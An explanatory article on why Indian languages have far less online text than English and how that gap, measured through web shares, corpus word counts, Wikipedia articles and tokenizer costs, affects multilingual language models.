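# The gap between English and Indian-language text online, and what it does to multilingual language models

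## India's languages and how a model learns from text

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn to write by processing enormous collections of text, most of it English. More than a billion people have an Indian language as their mother tongue, yet far less text in those languages is online. According to *Analysis of Indic Language Capabilities in LLMs* (Vaidya, Prabhakar and colleagues, 2025), ten Indian languages together make up under half a percent of Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages that many developers train on. Partly for that reason, models work less well in Indian languages than in English. Researchers have tried collecting more text, translating English text by machine, enlarging the Indian-language Wikipedias, and building or adapting models for India. Judging these remedies requires some knowledge of the languages, why people wrote so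 little of them online, and how developers make a model.

### The languages and their speakers

From here on, "Indian languages" means the 22 Scheduled languages, which are listed in the Eighth Schedule of the Indian Constitution. The speaker numbers come from *Language* (2018), the 2011 census report on languages by the Office of the Registrar General, India. In that census, 96.7% of India's 1.21 billion people gave a Scheduled language as their mother tongue.

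| Language | Speakers in 2011 (millions) | Family | Usual script in India |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 528.3 | Indo-Aryan | Devanagari |
| Bengali | 97.2 | Indo-Aryan | Bengali |
| Marathi | 83.0 | Indo-Aryan | Devanagari |
| Telugu | 81.1 | Dravidian | Telugu |
| Tamil | 69.0 | Dravidian | Tamil |
| Gujarati | 55.5 | Indo-Aryan | Gujarati |
| Urdu | 50.8 | Indo-Aryan | Perso-Arabic |
| Kannada | 43.7 | Dravidian | Kannada |
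| Odia | 37.5 | Indo-Aryan | Odia |
| Malayalam | 34.8 | Dravidian | Malayalam |
| Punjabi | 33.1 | Indo-Aryan | Gurmukhi |
| Assamese | 15.3 | Indo-Aryan | Bengali-Assamese |
| Maithili | 13.6 | Indo-Aryan | Devanagari |
| Santali | 7.4 | Austro-Asiatic | Ol Chiki |
| Kashmiri | 6.8 | Indo-Aryan | Perso-Arabic |
| Nepali | 2.9 | Indo-Aryan | Devanagari |
| Sindhi | 2.8 | Indo-Aryan | Perso-Arabic, Devanagari |
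| Dogri | 2.6 | Indo-Aryan | Devanagari |
| Konkani | 2.3 | Indo-Aryan | Devanagari |
| Manipuri | 1.8 | Tibeto-Burman | Meetei Mayek, Bengali |
| Bodo | 1.5 | Tibeto-Burman | Devanagari |
| Sanskrit | 0.02 | Indo-Aryan | Devanagari |

These figures are fifteen years old. Enumerators had begun the next population count in four states by December 1, 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Census 2027* (2026). Business Standard's *Population Census to be held from Jan 25 to Feb 28, 2027* (2026) reports that most of the country will follow between those dates. The questions cover mother tongue and other languages known, according to The Pioneer's *Census 2027 to collect mobile, Aadhaar, bank accounts, ID details alongside caste* (2026). New language tables could still take some time to appear, since the 2011 tables took seven years.

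Fifteen of the 22 languages are Indo-Aryan, which makes them distant relatives of English within the Indo-European family. Four are Dravidian, and these are the big languages of the south. Manipuri and Bodo, in the northeast, are Tibeto-Burman, and Santali is the only Austro-Asiatic language on the list. Family and script matter because a model can sometimes use in one language what it learned from a related one, an effect researchers call cross-lingual transfer. Marathi has a much larger relative in Hindi, which uses the same script and shares much of its vocabulary. Santali has neither a large relative nor a shared script. Vaidya and colleagues cite tests by Doddapaneni and colleagues in which models did sharply worse on Santali and Sindhi. The testers attributed the drop partly to the lack of a related language and a shared script.

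The "Hindi" row includes many other mother tongues. Census enumerators wrote down whatever name people gave for their mother tongue, which produced 19,569 different names, and officials then sorted these into 121 languages. Only 322 million of the 528 million people counted under Hindi named Hindi itself. Another 50.6 million said Bhojpuri, which is more than the total for Kannada, and 16.2 million said Chhattisgarhi. The India Forum's *India's Linguistic Diversity* quotes earlier scholarship saying that many such mother tongues would count as separate languages by linguists' standards. Maithili shows how much the grouping depends on administrative decisions, since the census counted it under Hindi until it joined the Eighth Schedule and then gave it its own row. A model that handles standard Hindi well may therefore work poorly for many of the 528 million. Some 40 million people speak languages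 outside the Schedule, including 10.4 million speakers of Bhili, who outnumber the speakers of each of the nine smallest Scheduled languages.

Only 259,678 people in India reported English as their mother tongue. About 83 million reported it as a second language and 46 million as a third, for a total of roughly 129 million speakers, or 10.6% of the population. By a rough estimate, only half of these speakers read and write English comfortably. Hindi has more second-language speakers in India (139 million) than English has speakers in total.

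### Why so little of this speech became digital text

People who speak one language often write in another, so the Indian web has less Hindi, Bengali and Marathi than those numbers would suggest. Dibyajyoti Ghosh, then a doctoral student at Jadavpur University who had worked on digitising Indian-script material, wrote in an essay of about 2015 that Indians talk mostly in languages other than English but increasingly write in English. Colleges usually teach in English and many office jobs require reports in it, so families have less reason to work at writing Marathi or Odia well. Article 348 of the Constitution also makes English the language of the Supreme Court and the high courts unless Parliament provides otherwise. At the end of the 2010s, the lectures on Swayam and NPTEL, India's public online teaching platforms, were in English, which many of the students found hard to follow.

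Men who speak fluent English also earn 32% more than men who speak none, and the gap among women is 22%, according to a study reported by Business Standard. Some of the difference for both groups may come from schooling or family background, but parents choosing a school will still notice it.

People who wanted to write in an Indian script on a computer had poor tools. Most of these scripts are abugidas, in which each basic sign stands for a consonant and the vowel is a mark attached to it. Devanagari has 33 consonants, 13 vowels and 12 vowel marks, and its consonants fuse into joint forms, so it doesn't fit easily on a keyboard designed for 26 letters. The government mandated a standard layout, InScript, but typists still typed only about 8 to 10 words a minute in Devanagari, compared with 20 to 30 in English. Mobile phones before the touchscreen offered almost no way to type Indian scripts.

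Indian-language text was also stored inconsistently. India was slow to adopt Unicode, the international standard that gives every character in every script its own number, and for years publishers and offices used proprietary fonts instead. Many of these fonts stored Indian letters under the codes for Latin ones. A Hindi page made this way looks right only on a machine with the font installed. Other machines show a string of stray English letters and punctuation, which is also what a web crawler collects. Recovering the Hindi takes a separate converter for each font.

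So people typed Indian languages in Latin letters, which Ghosh called the most common way of entering them. The spelling isn't fixed, so the Hindi word for mango appears as "am", "Am" or "aam". Librarians have a standard for romanised text, but it needs accent marks that are a nuisance to type. A lot of romanised writing is also code-mixed, with Hindi and English in the same sentence. Much of it is in private messages that no public crawl can reach, and the public part is hard for software to sort by language.

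Ghosh attributes the shortage of digitised Indian print mostly to funding. Indian institutions digitise Indian-script books on small budgets, while several rich countries have paid to digitise English ones. A scanned PDF is a set of pictures, and a language model can't train on it as text until optical character recognition (software that turns images of letters into characters) has converted it. A few projects went as far as producing text, such as the Bichitra archive of Rabindranath Tagore's works. Most big newspapers in Indian scripts had online editions by 2015, but the major book publishers did not sell e-books in those scripts, and Amazon's self-publishing service refused to list them. Very few scholarly journals were online.

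Ghosh wrote an essay rather than a survey, at a time when about a fifth of Indians were online. Cheap mobile data and better phone keyboards have since removed some of these obstacles. But text accumulates over decades, and easier typing today does not supply the forum posts, manuals and digitised books that accumulated in English in the meantime.

### How a multilingual model is made

Developers first assemble a corpus, the text used to train the model. They take web pages from an archive like Common Crawl, add Wikipedia and whatever books, code and papers they can get, and then remove duplicates, spam and broken pages. For a multilingual model, they also decide how much of each language to include. They can repeat pages in a language with little text so that the model trains on it more often, but repetition adds no new sentences or facts.

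A program called a tokenizer then cuts the text into tokens, the pieces a model reads and writes as single units. Developers build its fixed vocabulary from the character sequences that recur most in a sample of text. If the sample is mostly English, common English words become single tokens, while words in Indian languages tend to break into several, which makes Indian-language text slower and more expensive to process.

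Pretraining is the longest and most expensive stage. The model gets a stretch of text from the corpus and produces a probability for every possible next token. Training software compares those probabilities with the token that actually follows and computes a penalty, called the loss:

loss = −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the correct token.

If the model gave the right token a probability of 0.5, the loss is about 0.69; at 0.01, it is about 4.6. The software then adjusts the model's parameters, its internal numbers, slightly in the direction that would have reduced the loss, and repeats this over billions or trillions of tokens. The model learns Tamil verb endings and the name of Kerala's capital only because they help predict the next token, since nobody writes in a grammar or a list of facts. A language that supplies one token in a thousand therefore gets about one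 thousandth of this training, apart from what carries over from other languages. To improve a model in a particular language later, developers can resume the same process with new text, which is called continued pretraining.

A pretrained model can continue a text but is a poor assistant. In the last stage, tuning, developers train it on example requests with good answers, and often on ratings that people or another model give its answers. Gala and colleagues made Airavata, a Hindi model, by tuning an existing model on a collection of instruction datasets. Tuning uses far less text than pretraining. It can teach a model to answer politely in Hindi, but it is a slow way to teach the language itself.

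Some models are designed for Indian languages, and others learn them more or less as a by-product of broader training. Vaidya and colleagues surveyed more than 400 large language models and found 28 usable in at least one Indian language as of early 2025. Developers had trained or tuned ten of these specifically for India, and all ten covered Hindi. The rest were general multilingual models. If their developers gave any Indian language special attention, it was usually only Hindi. Meta's Llama 3.1, for instance, officially supported seven languages besides English, and Hindi was the only Indian one. The survey is old for this field, and its information on training data was incomplete even then, because developers had disclosed that data for only 17 of the 28 models.

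### What makes a language low-resource

A low-resource language is one with little digital text, speech or test data, however many people speak it. In the best-known attempt to grade languages this way, Joshi and colleagues (2020) sorted 2,485 languages into six classes, from 0 for those with almost no data to 5 for English and a few others. *Some Languages are More Equal than Others* (Ranathunga and de Silva, 2022) explains that the grading measures raw text by the number of Wikipedia pages in the language. It also measures labelled data (text that people have marked up for some task, such as tagging names) by the number of datasets in two large catalogues, LDC and ELRA.

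The classes don't depend on the number of speakers. Gujarati, which has 56 million native speakers according to Ranathunga and de Silva, is in class 1, the second lowest, along with Gorontalo, an endangered language with about a million. At the time, Google Translate, Facebook's language list and the main multilingual models included Gujarati but not Gorontalo.

That comparison also gives a reason to doubt the classes themselves. LDC and ELRA charge membership fees, and researchers on tight budgets often put their datasets elsewhere. When Ranathunga and de Silva redid the grading with datasets from Hugging Face, a free repository, 87 languages changed class and 84 of those moved up. Welsh, with under a million speakers, rose from class 1 to class 3. A Joshi class roughly indicates what certain catalogues held around 2020, and it is a poor guide to what exists for Gujarati now. Even with the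 added datasets, the amount of data in a language is more closely tied to money and institutions than to the number of speakers. Ranathunga and de Silva found a moderate correlation (0.56) between the number of Wikipedia articles in a language and the estimated economic output of its speakers.

### Less text, or less knowledge?

People use "the language gap" to mean two different shortages. One is a shortage of text, as when there are too few sentences in Santali for a model to learn how the language works. The other is a shortage of knowledge, as when nobody has explained a subject in the language anywhere a reader or a crawler can find it.

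Adding a million pages of Telugu film reviews and cricket reports to a corpus should improve a model's Telugu without adding to its knowledge of kidney disease. If a doctor writes one good Telugu article on kidney disease, it adds just a few hundred words to a corpus of trillions of tokens, but it may be the only article on the subject for a patient who reads only Telugu.

A model can have one of the two shortages without the other, because of cross-lingual transfer. A model that learned about kidneys from English text may be able to explain them in Telugu, if its Telugu is good enough. How reliably this happens is a question for experiments. If transfer works well, a modest amount of Telugu text lets the model express a great deal of its English knowledge in Telugu; otherwise, someone has to translate that knowledge into Telugu or write it from scratch.

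Some knowledge was never in English, such as local names for crops and illnesses, or how a particular district office actually handles a land record. Even a large volume of text in the right language doesn't guarantee that a model will learn it. Vaidya and colleagues relay a test in which Microsoft's Bing Chat, running on GPT-4, failed to produce the words Latin Americans use for footwear, although there is plenty of text in Spanish. Translating more English pages into Hindi or Bodo would not supply this knowledge, which has to come from people who have it.

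## Measuring the gap in text and knowledge

In 2026 one organisation estimated Hindi's share of the web at under 0.1%, and another estimated it at 3.77%. The two organisations count different things by different methods, and neither counts words, which language models train on. Researchers can measure the gap between English and an Indian language by counting websites, crawled pages, all web pages, encyclopaedia articles or words in cleaned corpora.

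### Three counts of the web

In August 2026, 49.5% of websites were in English, according to *Historical trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites* (2026) by W3Techs, a service that surveys the technology behind websites. Bengali reached 0.1% that month after a year just below that level. Hindi was below 0.1% in May, according to W3Techs' *Usage of Hindi as content language broken down by site elements* (2026). The shares for Tamil, Odia and Santali are too small for W3Techs to list.

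Common Crawl counts pages instead of sites. Each crawl is a sample of the web, and the one for October 2026 holds 2.16 billion pages, according to Common Crawl. A program called CLD2 guesses the language of every HTML page, and Common Crawl (2024) counts the page under the first language returned. *Generative AI Systems Miss Vast Bodies of Human Knowledge, Study Finds*, Slashdot's summary of an essay in the magazine Aeon, puts English at 44% of the archive, Hindi at 0.2% and Tamil at 0.04%.

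Some other languages account for a tiny share of pages. Keenable's *About 1.7 billion people speak a language that gets less than 0.1%* gives Gujarati 0.0127% of pages in the August 2026 crawl and Kashmiri 0.0000%. The report was generated by software, so its figures need checking against Common Crawl's own table. If they are right, a crawl of October's size would contain about 270,000 pages in Gujarati and at most about 1,000 in Kashmiri.

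The Observatory of Linguistic and Cultural Diversity in the Internet (OBDILCI) tries to estimate each language's share of all web pages. Its *WWW State of Multilingualism* (2026) gives English 20.08%, Hindi 3.77% and Bengali 1.48%. It also gives much lower figures for Indian languages on the million most visited sites. An earlier round of the project, which Pimienta (2022) describes in *Resource*, put Tamil at 0.51% of all web content.

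| Unit | Source | English | Hindi | Bengali | Tamil | English ÷ Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Websites, by home page | W3Techs | 49.5% | under 0.1% | 0.1% | not listed | over 495 |
| Crawled HTML pages | Slashdot | 44% | 0.2% | – | 0.04% | 220 |
| Million most visited sites | OBDILCI | 21.77% | 0.75% | 0.33% | – | 29 |
| All web pages (estimate) | OBDILCI | 20.08% | 3.77% | 1.48% | 0.51% (2022) | 5 |

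### Why the figures for Hindi disagree

W3Techs runs its language detector only on home pages. Daniel Pimienta of OBDILCI objects that this gives a site of ten pages the same weight as a site of ten thousand. The detector can also mistake a home page in another language for English, because such pages often include English words like "copyright". Pimienta's main complaint concerns sites that offer several languages, such as Facebook, which picks a language to suit the visitor. W3Techs records one language per home page, and Pimienta argues that it records English for these sites, so a Hindi version of the same site isn't counted.

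OBDILCI's figures for the million most visited sites allow a rough test of this complaint. About a third of those sites (33.7%) are multilingual, with seven languages each on average. That works out at three language versions per site:

0.663 × 1 + 0.337 × 7 ≈ 3.0

In OBDILCI's figures, which take these versions into account, English has 22% instead of W3Techs' 49.5%, and Hindi 0.75% instead of under 0.1%. The two organisations use different lists of sites, which may explain some of the difference, but it is large and in the direction Pimienta predicts.

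W3Techs' past results give another reason for doubt. *Historical yearly trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites* (2026) shows German falling from 6.0% of sites in January 2019 to 2.0% in January 2022, then climbing back to 5.9% by January 2026. English rises from 54.0% to 63.6% and drops to 49.4% over the same years. A change in the list of sites or in the detector is a more likely explanation than a real collapse and recovery in German publishing. Rounding also matters for languages with very small shares. Another W3Techs table has Hindi slipping from 0.1% to under 0.1%, which could reflect a change of a few thousandths of a percentage point.

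If every language version of a site is counted, Hindi's share of the web can overstate how much people write in Hindi, because many Hindi versions are probably machine translations. *Chitrakshara* (2026), a dataset of text and images from Indian-language websites, includes the Hindi pages of Alibaba, the Chinese trading site, among its five largest sources. The Hindi edition of a Russian military news site is in its top hundred.

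Common Crawl's 0.2% depends on which pages its crawler visits. The crawler skips sites that opt out and avoids overloading servers, so the biggest sites tend to be underrepresented. In December 2024 Common Crawl wrote that its data "has always been biased towards English content". Its staff have been adding non-English addresses to the crawler's starting list since October 2024 (Vaughan, 2025, *Web Languages Needing Review by Native Speakers*). The figure also depends on a language detector, which makes mistakes. Common Crawl's *CommonLID* (2026) is a new test of how well such detectors handle web text in 109 languages.

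### How OBDILCI arrives at 3.77%

OBDILCI's figure for the whole web is an estimate from a model. It contains no count of Hindi pages. For each language, the model takes five shares of the world total and averages them:

content share = (connected speakers + use of applications + internet traffic + support in software and translation programs + national ratings for digital services) ÷ 5

OBDILCI's *Indicators for the Presence of Languages in the Internet* (2025) estimates that Hindi has 4.27% of the world's connected speakers and 3.77% of web content. The economic reasoning is that when more speakers of a language come online, governments, businesses and schools produce more pages for them. Pimienta reports that a language's share of content divided by its share of connected speakers has always been between 0.5 and 1.5 for languages with "full digital existence".

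Anyone measuring the gap wants to find out whether Hindi has a full digital existence. The model adjusts for some related factors, such as software support, but it starts by assuming that the link between speakers and pages holds. But many Hindi speakers write in English or in Latin letters, for the reasons Ghosh described, which breaks that link.

The model is also weak at comparing languages within India, because it applies the same rate of internet access to every language in a country and most of its other data are national too. In the 2022 results, the ratio of content to connected speakers is 0.82 or 0.83 for Marathi, Telugu, Tamil, Gujarati and Kannada. The model gives Tamil about 1.4 times as much web content as Gujarati, mainly because Tamil has more speakers. Yet Tamil Wikipedia has six times as many articles as Gujarati Wikipedia. Pimienta acknowledges that the assumption about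 access rules out comparing languages within a country.

OBDILCI gives a margin of error of 20% either way, which would put Hindi between about 3.0% and 4.5%. That margin is credible only if the economic premise holds for Hindi. Another reason for caution is that OBDILCI's figure for Hindi's share of the whole web is five times its figure for the million most visited sites. OBDILCI attributes such differences to a European bias in the lists of popular sites. Chinese fits that explanation, with 2.77% of the popular sites and 19.04% of the whole web, although the second figure comes from the same model.

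Common Crawl has 220 English pages for every Hindi page, which is hard to reconcile with the ratio of about five to one implied by OBDILCI's model. If both were right, Common Crawl's crawler would be about 40 times as likely to reach an English page as a Hindi one. Pages inside social networks and apps, which crawlers can't enter, might explain part of the difference, but probably not all of it. Hindi's true share is probably above W3Techs' figure and below OBDILCI's.

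### Words in cleaned corpora

Once developers have cleaned the crawled pages, they count what remains in words or tokens. Hugging Face publishes a cleaned English web corpus called FineWeb and a counterpart for other languages called FineWeb2. According to NVIDIA and AI4Bharat's *Scaling Synthetic Pre-training Data and Evaluation for Indic LLMs* (2026), a paper by the American chipmaker and an Indian research lab, FineWeb has over 14 trillion English words and FineWeb2 has 11.17 billion Hindi words:

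14,000 billion ÷ 11.17 billion ≈ 1,250

The 14 trillion may be tokens instead of words, since descriptions of FineWeb usually give its size in tokens. Anoop Kunchukuttan counted one set of Indian English text both ways in *The Evolving Landscape of Indic Language Pre-training Corpora*. Its 7.91 billion words came to 9.34 billion tokens with one tokenizer and 10.60 billion with another, or 1.18 to 1.34 tokens per word. At those rates, 14 trillion tokens would be 10.4 to 11.9 trillion words, and the ratio to Hindi would fall to between about 940 and 1,060. With either unit, English has roughly a thousand times as much text.

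FineWeb2 holds only part of the public Hindi text. Kunchukuttan added up the main public corpora and got 61.06 billion Hindi words in about 126 million documents. The largest, HPLT 3.0, has 19.40 billion words, nearly twice the 10.22 billion Kunchukuttan counted in FineWeb2. NVIDIA and AI4Bharat's count for FineWeb2 is slightly higher. The choice of crawls and cleaning rules alone can therefore almost double the amount of Hindi in a corpus.

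The total of 61 billion overstates the amount of distinct text because most of these corpora draw on overlapping Common Crawl snapshots, so the same news story can appear in several of them. The total also includes 6.63 billion words that FineWeb2's filters removed, about 39% of the Hindi it started with. It leaves out 3.35 billion words of translated text, which is sensible for a count of what people wrote. The amount of distinct, usable Hindi in public corpora is probably between HPLT's 19 billion words and the full 61 billion.

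More Hindi may still be recoverable. Kunchukuttan describes a project called MILA that extracted 410 billion tokens of Indian-language text from Common Crawl but had not yet released it. The Hindi tally is only 90 to 105 billion tokens, depending on the tokenizer. MILA's figure covers many languages, so it doesn't show how much new Hindi the project found.

A fair comparison of these amounts requires dividing them by the number of speakers. Pimienta's 2022 data include 10.36 billion speakers worldwide, which exceeds the world's population because someone who speaks three languages counts three times. English accounts for 13.01% of that total, or about 1.35 billion speakers, and Hindi for 5.80%, or about 601 million. Both figures include second-language speakers.

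| Hindi text | Hindi words per speaker | English words per speaker | English ÷ Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb2, 11.17 billion words | 19 | 10,400 | 560 |
| Kunchukuttan's tally, 61.06 billion words | 102 | 10,400 | 102 |

If FineWeb's 14 trillion figure counts tokens rather than words, English has 7,800 to 8,800 words per speaker. The ratios then fall to 420–470 for FineWeb2 and 76–87 for the larger tally. The FineWeb2 row is fairer because it compares two cleaned corpora from the same publisher. The other row compares a single English corpus with nearly all public Hindi text, including duplicates.

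Counting second-language speakers also makes the gap look smaller, because most English speakers learned English as a second language. Counting only native speakers would greatly increase the number of words per person for English but change Hindi's figure much less.

OBDILCI's estimates imply a much smaller gap per speaker between English and Hindi, only about two to one. English has 1.42 times its proportional share of web content, and Hindi has 0.66 times. A government report could therefore cite a ratio of two while a developer cites 560 for the same gap.

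Kunchukuttan treats the amount of Hindi text as the upper limit for the others and notes that public web corpora lean heavily towards the top 10 to 12 Indian languages. There must therefore be more than a thousand times as much English text as Odia or Santali text, and probably far more.

### Counting knowledge

Counting words is a poor way to measure the shortage of knowledge, but counting Wikipedia articles gives a rough measure, because each article is supposed to cover a separate subject. English Wikipedia had 7,274,229 articles in December 2026. The 20 editions in Scheduled languages had 1.92 million between them, and Bodo and Dogri had no edition. The last column below is the number of articles divided by the number of mother-tongue speakers in the 2011 Indian census.

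| Language | Articles, December 2026 | Articles per million speakers in India |
|---|---|---|
| Urdu | 737,364 | 14,500 |
| Bengali | 193,830 | 2,000 |
| Tamil | 192,738 | 2,800 |
| Hindi | 172,538 | 330 |
| Telugu | 132,071 | 1,600 |
| Marathi | 104,691 | 1,300 |
| Malayalam | 89,561 | 2,600 |
| Punjabi (Gurmukhi script) | 59,767 | 1,800 |
| Kannada | 35,528 | 810 |
| Gujarati | 30,951 | 560 |
| Nepali | 30,149 | 10,400 |
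| Assamese | 27,059 | 1,800 |
| Sindhi | 23,984 | 8,600 |
| Odia | 21,334 | 570 |
| Santali | 16,757 | 2,300 |
| Maithili | 14,367 | 1,100 |
| Sanskrit | 12,594 | too few speakers to compare |
| Kashmiri | 12,005 | 1,800 |
| Manipuri | 10,534 | 5,900 |
| Konkani | 3,647 | 1,600 |
| Bodo | no edition | – |
| Dogri | no edition | – |

English has 42 times as many articles as Hindi, and about 19 times as many per speaker by Pimienta's worldwide speaker numbers. That gap is much narrower than the one in corpus words, but it is still wide given that Hindi speakers are the fourth-largest language community online.

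Hindi has fewer articles than Bengali or Tamil, and the fewest per speaker. Santali is one of the hardest languages for models, yet it has about seven times as many articles per speaker as Hindi. This is partly because an encyclopaedia needs some minimum number of articles to be useful, so a small community's total looks large when divided by its number of speakers. The figures for Urdu, Bengali, Nepali and Sindhi are also too high, because many of their speakers and editors live in Pakistan, Bangladesh or Nepal.

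Urdu has more than a third of all the articles in Scheduled languages, following a sudden rise in its count. Article totals are easy to inflate. Cebuano Wikipedia, in a language of the Philippines, has 6.1 million articles but only 203 active users, because a program wrote most of it. Altmetric, a company that tracks citations of research, indexes only editions with more than 1,000 active editors, partly to avoid collections of automatic translations. In December 2026, Bengali was the only Scheduled language above that threshold.

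Length gives some idea of how much an article explains. In Kunchukuttan's data, the average Hindi Wikipedia article has 335 words, about the same as the average document in Vaarta (337), a corpus of news stories. Hindi web documents in HPLT average 534 words. Hindi Wikipedia has about 60 million words in all, roughly a thousandth of the total Hindi word count. It hardly affects a model's grammar and vocabulary, but its text is unusually dense in facts.

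Counts of articles and words don't measure which subjects a language's text covers. Kunchukuttan points out that most Indian-language corpora have no topic labels, so it's difficult to work out how much of their Hindi text deals with medicine, law or engineering. The sites the text comes from give some indication. At least nine of the fifteen largest sources in *Chitrakshara*'s list are news outlets or news portals. The largest is the Hindi edition of a health information site, so the collection covers more than news, but a developer would still expect such a corpus to be much stronger on recent events than on chemistry.

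Wikidata, the database of facts behind Wikipedia, gives a more detailed measure. Each person, place or thing has a numbered entry, to which volunteers add a name (the "label") and a short description in multiple languages. *Initial Evaluation of Potential Bias in Coverage of Humans in Wikidata* (Kronk, 2026) covers 6.5 million entries about people, downloaded on August 6, 2026. All of them had an English label, while 68.2% had one in German, 41.5% in Mandarin and 18.2% in Hindi. Only 8.4% had a Hindi description, compared with 88.1% that had an English one.

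The Hindi label figure works out at almost 1.2 million people, several times the total number of articles on Hindi Wikipedia. A label is only a name written in Devanagari, so a reader could find the person but might learn nothing else about them. The sample also covers only people, and because the English figure is exactly 100%, the download may have left out people without an English label. That would exclude anyone labelled only in Hindi or Tamil. It is also unclear what the 18.2% figure measures, because Kronk's abstract gives it as the coverage of non-English descriptions, while the results section gives it as the coverage of Hindi labels.

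### What Indian-language sources hold that English lacks

All of these measures treat English as the full set and estimate how much of it an Indian language has. There seems to be no direct count of the knowledge that Indian-language sources hold and English ones lack. The closest evidence is not specific to Indian languages. *Evaluating the diversity of scientific discourse on twentyone multilingual Wikipedias* (Taylor, Proven and Areia, 2025) compared the scholarly publications cited in English Wikipedia with those cited in 20 other editions, using data from August 2022. The other editions cited about 1.46 million publications that English Wikipedia did not, or 42% of the total.

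None of those editions was in an Indian language, so the result may not apply to editions that are. Of the publications cited in German Wikipedia, 54% appeared in no other edition in the study, compared with under 10% for Vietnamese. The smaller editions generally overlapped most with English. All the Scheduled-language editions except Urdu are still smaller than the Greek edition, the smallest in the study, so they may cite few publications that English Wikipedia doesn't.

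Scholarly citations are also a poor measure of local knowledge, which people often pass on by word of mouth. Slashdot's summary mentions a study of medicinal plants in North America, the northwest Amazon and New Guinea, in which more than 75% of the 12,495 plant uses were known in only one local language. The study didn't cover India, but a similar pattern there would not be surprising, since the country has many languages and a long history of herbal medicine.

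Some local material is already online. *Chitrakshara*'s top hundred sources include news sites for Madhya Pradesh and Chhattisgarh and a blog about Tamil comics, each with tens of thousands of entries. English newspapers cover some of the same events but are unlikely to cover every district council or comic book. Kunchukuttan notes that much other material, including literary works, school textbooks and official documents, is "locked" in PDFs.

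Some regional knowledge is written in English. Kunchukuttan counts 10.8 billion words of English from Indian sources in two corpora, more than the Hindi in FineWeb2 by the same count, and notes that such text often covers Indian subjects that get little coverage on the Indian-language web. A model might learn more about land records in Odisha from Indian English newspapers than from the available Odia text. An Odia speaker who doesn't know English would then depend on the model to convey that knowledge in Odia.

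### Which measure for which question

For a developer, the most useful measure is the number of words in a cleaned corpus, because cleaned text is close to what a model will train on. The English and Hindi corpora should be cleaned similarly and counted in the same unit. Common Crawl's page table is a quick way to see how much raw text a language has before anyone spends money on cleaning, especially for languages with no published word count.

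Site counts are useful for judging whether businesses and public bodies serve people in their own language. OBDILCI's figures for the million most visited sites are better for this than W3Techs', because they count Hindi when a bank or shop offers it alongside English. OBDILCI's estimate for the whole web can help compare large languages across countries, if the reader keeps its premise in mind, but it can't show whether Kannada is doing better than Telugu.

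A health ministry or a school board cares more about whether people can find an explanation they can read. Article counts are a start, but it would be better to take a fixed list of subjects, such as common illnesses or the school science syllabus, and record whether each has an article in the language and how long it is. Wikidata labels can show which of those subjects even have a name in the language.

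The safest way to track progress over time is to keep the same source and method and to look at the underlying numbers as well as the percentages. The number of Hindi pages could double and Hindi's share could still fall if English grew faster, which might happen now that software can write in both languages.

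## How Indian scripts are cut into tokens, and what that costs

Indian-language text usually breaks into more tokens than the same text in English. This makes a model slower and more expensive to use. It also means that less text fits in each request, because every model has a limit on how many tokens it can handle at once.

### Byte-pair encoding

Most current models use byte-pair encoding. It starts from bytes, the units in which computers store text. The 256 possible bytes can be combined to represent any script. A program finds the pair of neighbouring tokens that occurs most often in a sample of text and adds the joined pair to the vocabulary as a new token. It then replaces that pair with the new token throughout the sample and counts again. The program stops when the vocabulary reaches a size chosen by the developer, often between 100,000 and 260,000 tokens.

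In UTF-8, the usual way of storing Unicode text, "hello" takes five bytes, and four merges turn it into a single token. The Hindi greeting नमस्ते (namaste) has six Unicode characters, or code points: four consonants, a vowel sign, and a sign that joins two of the consonants. Each code point takes three bytes, so the word takes 18.

| Character | न | म | स | ◌् | त | ◌े |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
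| Bytes | E0 A4 A8 | E0 A4 AE | E0 A4 B8 | E0 A5 8D | E0 A4 A4 | E0 A5 87 |

With no merges, the word is 18 tokens. Four of its characters begin with the bytes E0 A4, so merging that pair cuts the count to 14, and merging E0 A5 cuts it to 12. Six more merges make each character a single token, and another five join the characters into one token. The word needs 13 merges in total, while "hello" needs four. The first few merges also help with every other Devanagari word, but only once they are in the vocabulary.

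Pairs from Indian scripts compete with English pairs for places in the tokenizer's vocabulary. If a sample has a thousand times as much English as Hindi, a pair that appears once in every thousand Hindi words ranks level with one that appears once in every million English words. Fragments of rare English words then fill the vocabulary before common Hindi words do. *BrahmicTokenizer-131K* (Shravan, 2026) found that only 5,202 of the 131,072 tokens in the vocabulary of the language model Mistral-Nemo contain characters from the nine main Indian scripts, and none contain Odia. Mistral-Nemo's tokenizer splits a 37-character Odia sentence into 99 tokens, while one that Shravan built with the same vocabulary size splits it into 21.

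Some tokenizers have a second problem, which more Indian text can't fix. Before merging anything, a tokenizer splits text into words, and it never merges across those splits. Many tokenizers use a rule from GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, that defines a word as a run of letters. Unicode classifies Indian vowel signs as marks, not letters, so the rule cuts नमस्ते into four pieces (नमस, ◌्, त and ◌े), and the word always takes at least four tokens. Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun (2026), in *Vowel Signs Are Not Letters*, found this problem while building a Nepali tokenizer. When they raised the Nepali share of the sample from 5% to 95%, the number of tokens per word changed by only 1.7%. With a rule that allowed marks inside words, the same increase changed it by 33.9%.

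### Tokens per word and the token ratio

Researchers use two measures. Tokens per word, also called "fertility", is the number of tokens in a text divided by the number of words. The token ratio compares two versions of the same text:

token ratio = tokens in the Indian-language version ÷ tokens in the English version

Tokens per word is a misleading way to compare costs across languages, because words carry different amounts of meaning in different languages. It is better to compare the number of tokens needed for the same sentences. With GPT-4o's tokenizer, Shravan counts 3.50 tokens per word for Malayalam, 1.64 for Hindi and 1.22 for English, which suggests that Malayalam needs 2.9 times as many tokens as English, and Hindi 1.3 times. On the same sentences, the token ratios are 1.95 for Malayalam and 1.57 for Hindi, because Malayalam uses fewer, longer words than English, while Hindi uses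 more words. *Fewer Words, Not Fewer Tokens* (2026) makes the same point about Sanskrit, where compounds and the fusing of neighbouring words keep the word count low.

### How the ratios have changed

In 2023, Petrov and colleagues found that a text could need up to 15 times as many tokens in one language as in another. The same year, Ahia, Kumar and colleagues found in *Do All Languages Cost the Same?* that ChatGPT needed up to five times as many tokens for Telugu as for English. ChatGPT could then handle only 4,096 tokens at a time. Adding a solved example to the request often improved results, but in a news summarisation test most Telugu items left no room for even one.

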